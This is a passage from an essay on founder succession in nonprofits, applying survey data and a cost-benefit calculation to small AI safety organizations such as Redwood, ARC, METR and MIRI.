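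Kislenko and Barr think boards can prevent most of the damage, but founders usually choose the first directors, often for their loyalty. They recommend that directors talk to staff without the founder present, spread management duties among several people, and recruit new members who aren't already attached to the founder's vision. Their evidence comes from interviews with 34 founders and board members, according to PANL Perspectives, a publication at Carleton University. These interviews can help explain how the problem develops, but they don't measure how common it is.

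Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) argues that the egotism, poor delegation and botched transitions attributed to founder's syndrome are also common in organizations not run by a founder. Some writers treat a founder's denial as another symptom, so people can use the label to unfairly dismiss a founder who may be right that the organization is drifting from its mission.

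The article identifies only one empirical study of the syndrome, a 2002 survey of Colorado nonprofits by Stephen Block and Steven Rosenberg. Founder-led organizations were less likely than others to limit directors' terms (31% versus 49%) and to hold board meetings at least quarterly (80% versus 87%). But they were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year and to get full attendance at board meetings. They also tended to have smaller budgets, which might explain why fewer had formal rules. The article describes the results as inconclusive, which seems fair.

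The public record shows little sign of founders of AI safety groups clinging to their titles. Christiano left for government, Soares gave up the top job, and Nate Thomas moved from running Redwood to chairing its board. More often, colleagues and donors keep relying on someone who has handed over the job. Term limits and performance reviews, the usual remedies for founder's syndrome, would do little to reduce that reliance, and written reasoning and a strong deputy would help more.

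### How many nonprofits have a plan

Most nonprofits have no written succession plan. Cornelius and colleagues found one at 17% of organizations in 2011, and the Kansas City Fed cites a figure of 27% from BoardSource, which supports nonprofit boards. In and around Memphis, the share rose from less than 10% to 29% over several years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Without a Succession Plan, You're Cruisin' for a Bruisin'*. BoardSource ran another survey in 2026, but the early findings described in Leading with Intent's *Available Briefs* cover board size, term limits, committees, meetings and recruitment.

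In the most recent figures, from 2026, 13% of Canadian charities had a well-defined succession plan, 21% were working on one, 24% dealt with succession case by case, and 38% had no formal plan, according to the Charity Insights Canada Project's *Planning for Tomorrow*. In 2023, 12% had a well-defined plan. About a fifth of charities have said every year that they were working on a plan, but the share with a finished one has barely changed, so many of these efforts probably stall.

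When the Canadian researchers asked about obstacles to succession planning, 42% of charities cited a lack of time and resources, 36% cited other priorities, 31% said they were too small, and 21% said they lacked the expertise. Small AI safety groups could give any of these answers. A small group can write a shorter plan, but it still has reason to have one, because losing one person affects a group of five more than a group of fifty.

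Leaders may also avoid the subject because they worry that the board will doubt their commitment. Anne Wallestad, then chief executive of BoardSource, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that her annual reviews had included discussions about her tenure. Not every executive has that opportunity. In a survey by Cornelius and colleagues, 45% of executives hadn't had a performance evaluation in the previous year.

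Boards can also stop supporting a new executive too soon. In the same survey, 52% of executives in their first year were very happy in the job, compared with 37% of those in years one to three. Cornelius and colleagues concluded that many boards treat hiring as the end of the transition. A third of current executives had followed someone who was fired or forced to resign, so a plan that covers only amicable departures would miss a common case.

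Tuomala and colleagues found that founders were most likely to leave after around ten years and again after 25, and they suggest that boards prepare before those points. AI safety groups need to prepare sooner, because Redwood changed chief executive after about two years and ARC after about three.

### Support for new founders

AI safety groups may well have emergency plans that outsiders can't see, because a document listing account holders and passwords should stay private. Outsiders can better use the public record to judge the support the field offers its leaders, much of which is for starting organizations.

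Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training program MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who build organizations. Researchers often get higher pay and better access to advisers, so talented people have little reason to start something new. Kidd thought grantmakers had made this worse by deliberately slowing the growth of some young groups. He wanted podcasts and career advisers to feature founders, and funders to invite proposals for new organizations. Founders could already turn to incubators such as Halcyon Futures, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, and to a network for AI safety founders.

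Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest as a founder, and described the post as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like". None of the proposals covers replacing a founder, training a second chief executive or finding an interim one. But the argument is relevant to succession, because if researchers have more status than managers, a capable researcher has less reason to accept the top job when it opens up. Raising the status of founders alone could make this worse, because a good deputy might leave to start a new group instead of taking over an old one.

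One critic replied that nonprofits can't rely on a market to show whether their work is useful, so their leaders need their own understanding of the field's main problems. The critic thought that the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy's community-building work and MATS itself had all suffered because their leaders lacked this understanding. Kidd agreed that founders of research groups should often lead research papers, but wasn't convinced that researchers should have run the Centre for Effective Altruism.

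The disagreement affects who could replace a researcher who founded a group. If the critic is right, the board has to choose from the few people who understand the research and are willing to manage. Otherwise it can also consider experienced managers. The experience of METR and MIRI with managers as chief executives is mild evidence that such managers can do the job, though in each case a leading researcher stayed on alongside the new chief executive.

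In the same discussion, Kidd estimated that the field had produced about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. In Canada, 39% of charities changed senior leaders at least once between 2022 and 2025, which implies a yearly rate of roughly 12 to 15%. At that rate, 150 organizations would have about 17 to 23 changes a year. That is enough work for a shared pool of interim leaders or a specialist recruiter, which few five-person organizations could pay for alone. Funders could cover the cost more easily than individual boards could.

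### Should the group outlive its leader?

All these tools seem designed to keep the organization going, which may not be the right goal for a group built on one person's ideas. Its researchers may have joined to work on those ideas, and nobody else may be able to revise them. A successor could then continue the agenda for years without being able to tell whether it was still worth pursuing. If the group merges with another, shrinks to one project or closes, its staff can move to places where someone has a research direction they believe in, and donors can fund those places instead. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt reasoned somewhat like this in 2023, when they planned to dissolve Redwood and take their ideas to AI companies.

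Short timelines strengthen the case against succession planning. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if there is no slowdown. If that is close to right, a group that spends months preparing for a departure in 2030 is wasting time it could have spent on research.

People who want such groups to continue after a founder leaves can point to what the organization has apart from its founder. A working team takes a long time to assemble, and its members may scatter if the organization closes. The organization may also have datasets, software, reserves, tax-exempt status, and agreements with AI companies that a new group would have to negotiate again. Kislenko and Barr remind directors that their duty is to the mission, not the founder. On this view, short AI timelines make a smooth handover more important, because a six-month interruption matters far more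 if only two years remain.

How easily a successor can take over depends on the kind of work. METR's tests, data and relationships with companies would be useful to almost any competent successor. ARC's theoretical program would be harder to pass on, though its 2025 benchmark made that easier. Before a founder leaves, the board can ask the staff, without the founder in the room, what result would persuade them to abandon the current approach. If they can answer and would know what to try next, the group has a good chance of managing without the founder. If they would have to ask the founder, the board should consider closure or a merger as seriously as a search for a successor.

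Closing well also takes preparation, because someone has to finish or hand over the research, give staff time to find jobs, store the data and pass the remaining money to another charity. A board can therefore write a succession plan without deciding whether the group should survive, and can include conditions for closing. Such a plan could have helped Redwood's employees in 2023, when their jobs were at risk.

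### Is preparation worth the time?

A small calculation shows when preparation pays. All the starting numbers are assumptions. Suppose a group has five researchers, its leader has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and a departure costs the whole group half a year of output. The expected loss is

5 researchers × 0.15 × 0.5 years = 0.375 researcher-years per year

Suppose preparation costs 0.2 researcher-years a year. With 230 working days in a year, that is 46 days. It would cover half a day a month from each researcher for written reasoning (30 days), 12 days for a deputy to attend board and funder meetings, and 3 or 4 days to maintain an emergency plan. Preparation pays if it prevents more than

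0.2 ÷ 0.375 = 53% of the loss

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss per year | Share that preparation must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 53% |
| 5% chance of leaving | 0.125 | 160%, so it can't pay |
| 35% chance of leaving | 0.875 | 23% |
| Three months of output lost | 0.188 | 107%, so it can't pay |
| A full year of output lost | 0.75 | 27% |
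| One departure in five closes the group and costs each researcher 1.5 years | 0.525 | 38% |
| Six-month vacancy, then the other four lose 8% of their output for four years | 0.267 | 75% |

The Canadian figures make 15% a reasonable starting point. ARC, MIRI, METR, Redwood and CLR together changed chief executives about seven times from 2023 to 2026, or roughly 35% a year per organization, but they are well-known cases partly because their leaders changed. The last row uses the 8% loss found among coauthors of scientists who died, which suggests that half a year of lost output may be somewhat too pessimistic for a group that doesn't close.

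Nobody has measured how much of the loss preparation prevents. We can make a rough estimate from the Bridgespan figures if we generously assume that keeping the founder involved and promoting an insider caused the better results. The share of successors who didn't last three years fell from 35% to 27%, a reduction of 23%. The share of transitions that organizations didn't call successful fell from 31% to 12%, a reduction of 61%. The 53% threshold lies between these estimates, so the full package could easily be a waste of time for a group of five.

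Emergency plans and written reasoning can be judged separately. An emergency plan that takes three days a year uses 0.013 researcher-years, and is worthwhile if it prevents 3.5% of the expected loss. Even with a 5% chance of departure, it would need to prevent only about 10%. The case for written reasoning is less certain because it takes up most of the time, but a group might want it anyway to train new staff or catch its own mistakes.

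Short timelines make upfront work riskier than small yearly tasks, which a group can stop doing at any time. Suppose a group spends 0.4 researcher-years at the start on writing up its past reasoning, and this prevents half of the original expected loss, or 0.1875 researcher-years a year. The group would need a little more than two years to recover that time, so the work would be a net loss if AI took over the research in 18 months.

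The value of research may also change as AI advances. If a month of research next year is worth twice as much as a month now, preparation today has to prevent only 27% of next year's loss instead of 53%. If a month now is worth twice as much as a month next year, because later work builds on it, the threshold rises to 107% and the full package can't be worthwhile.
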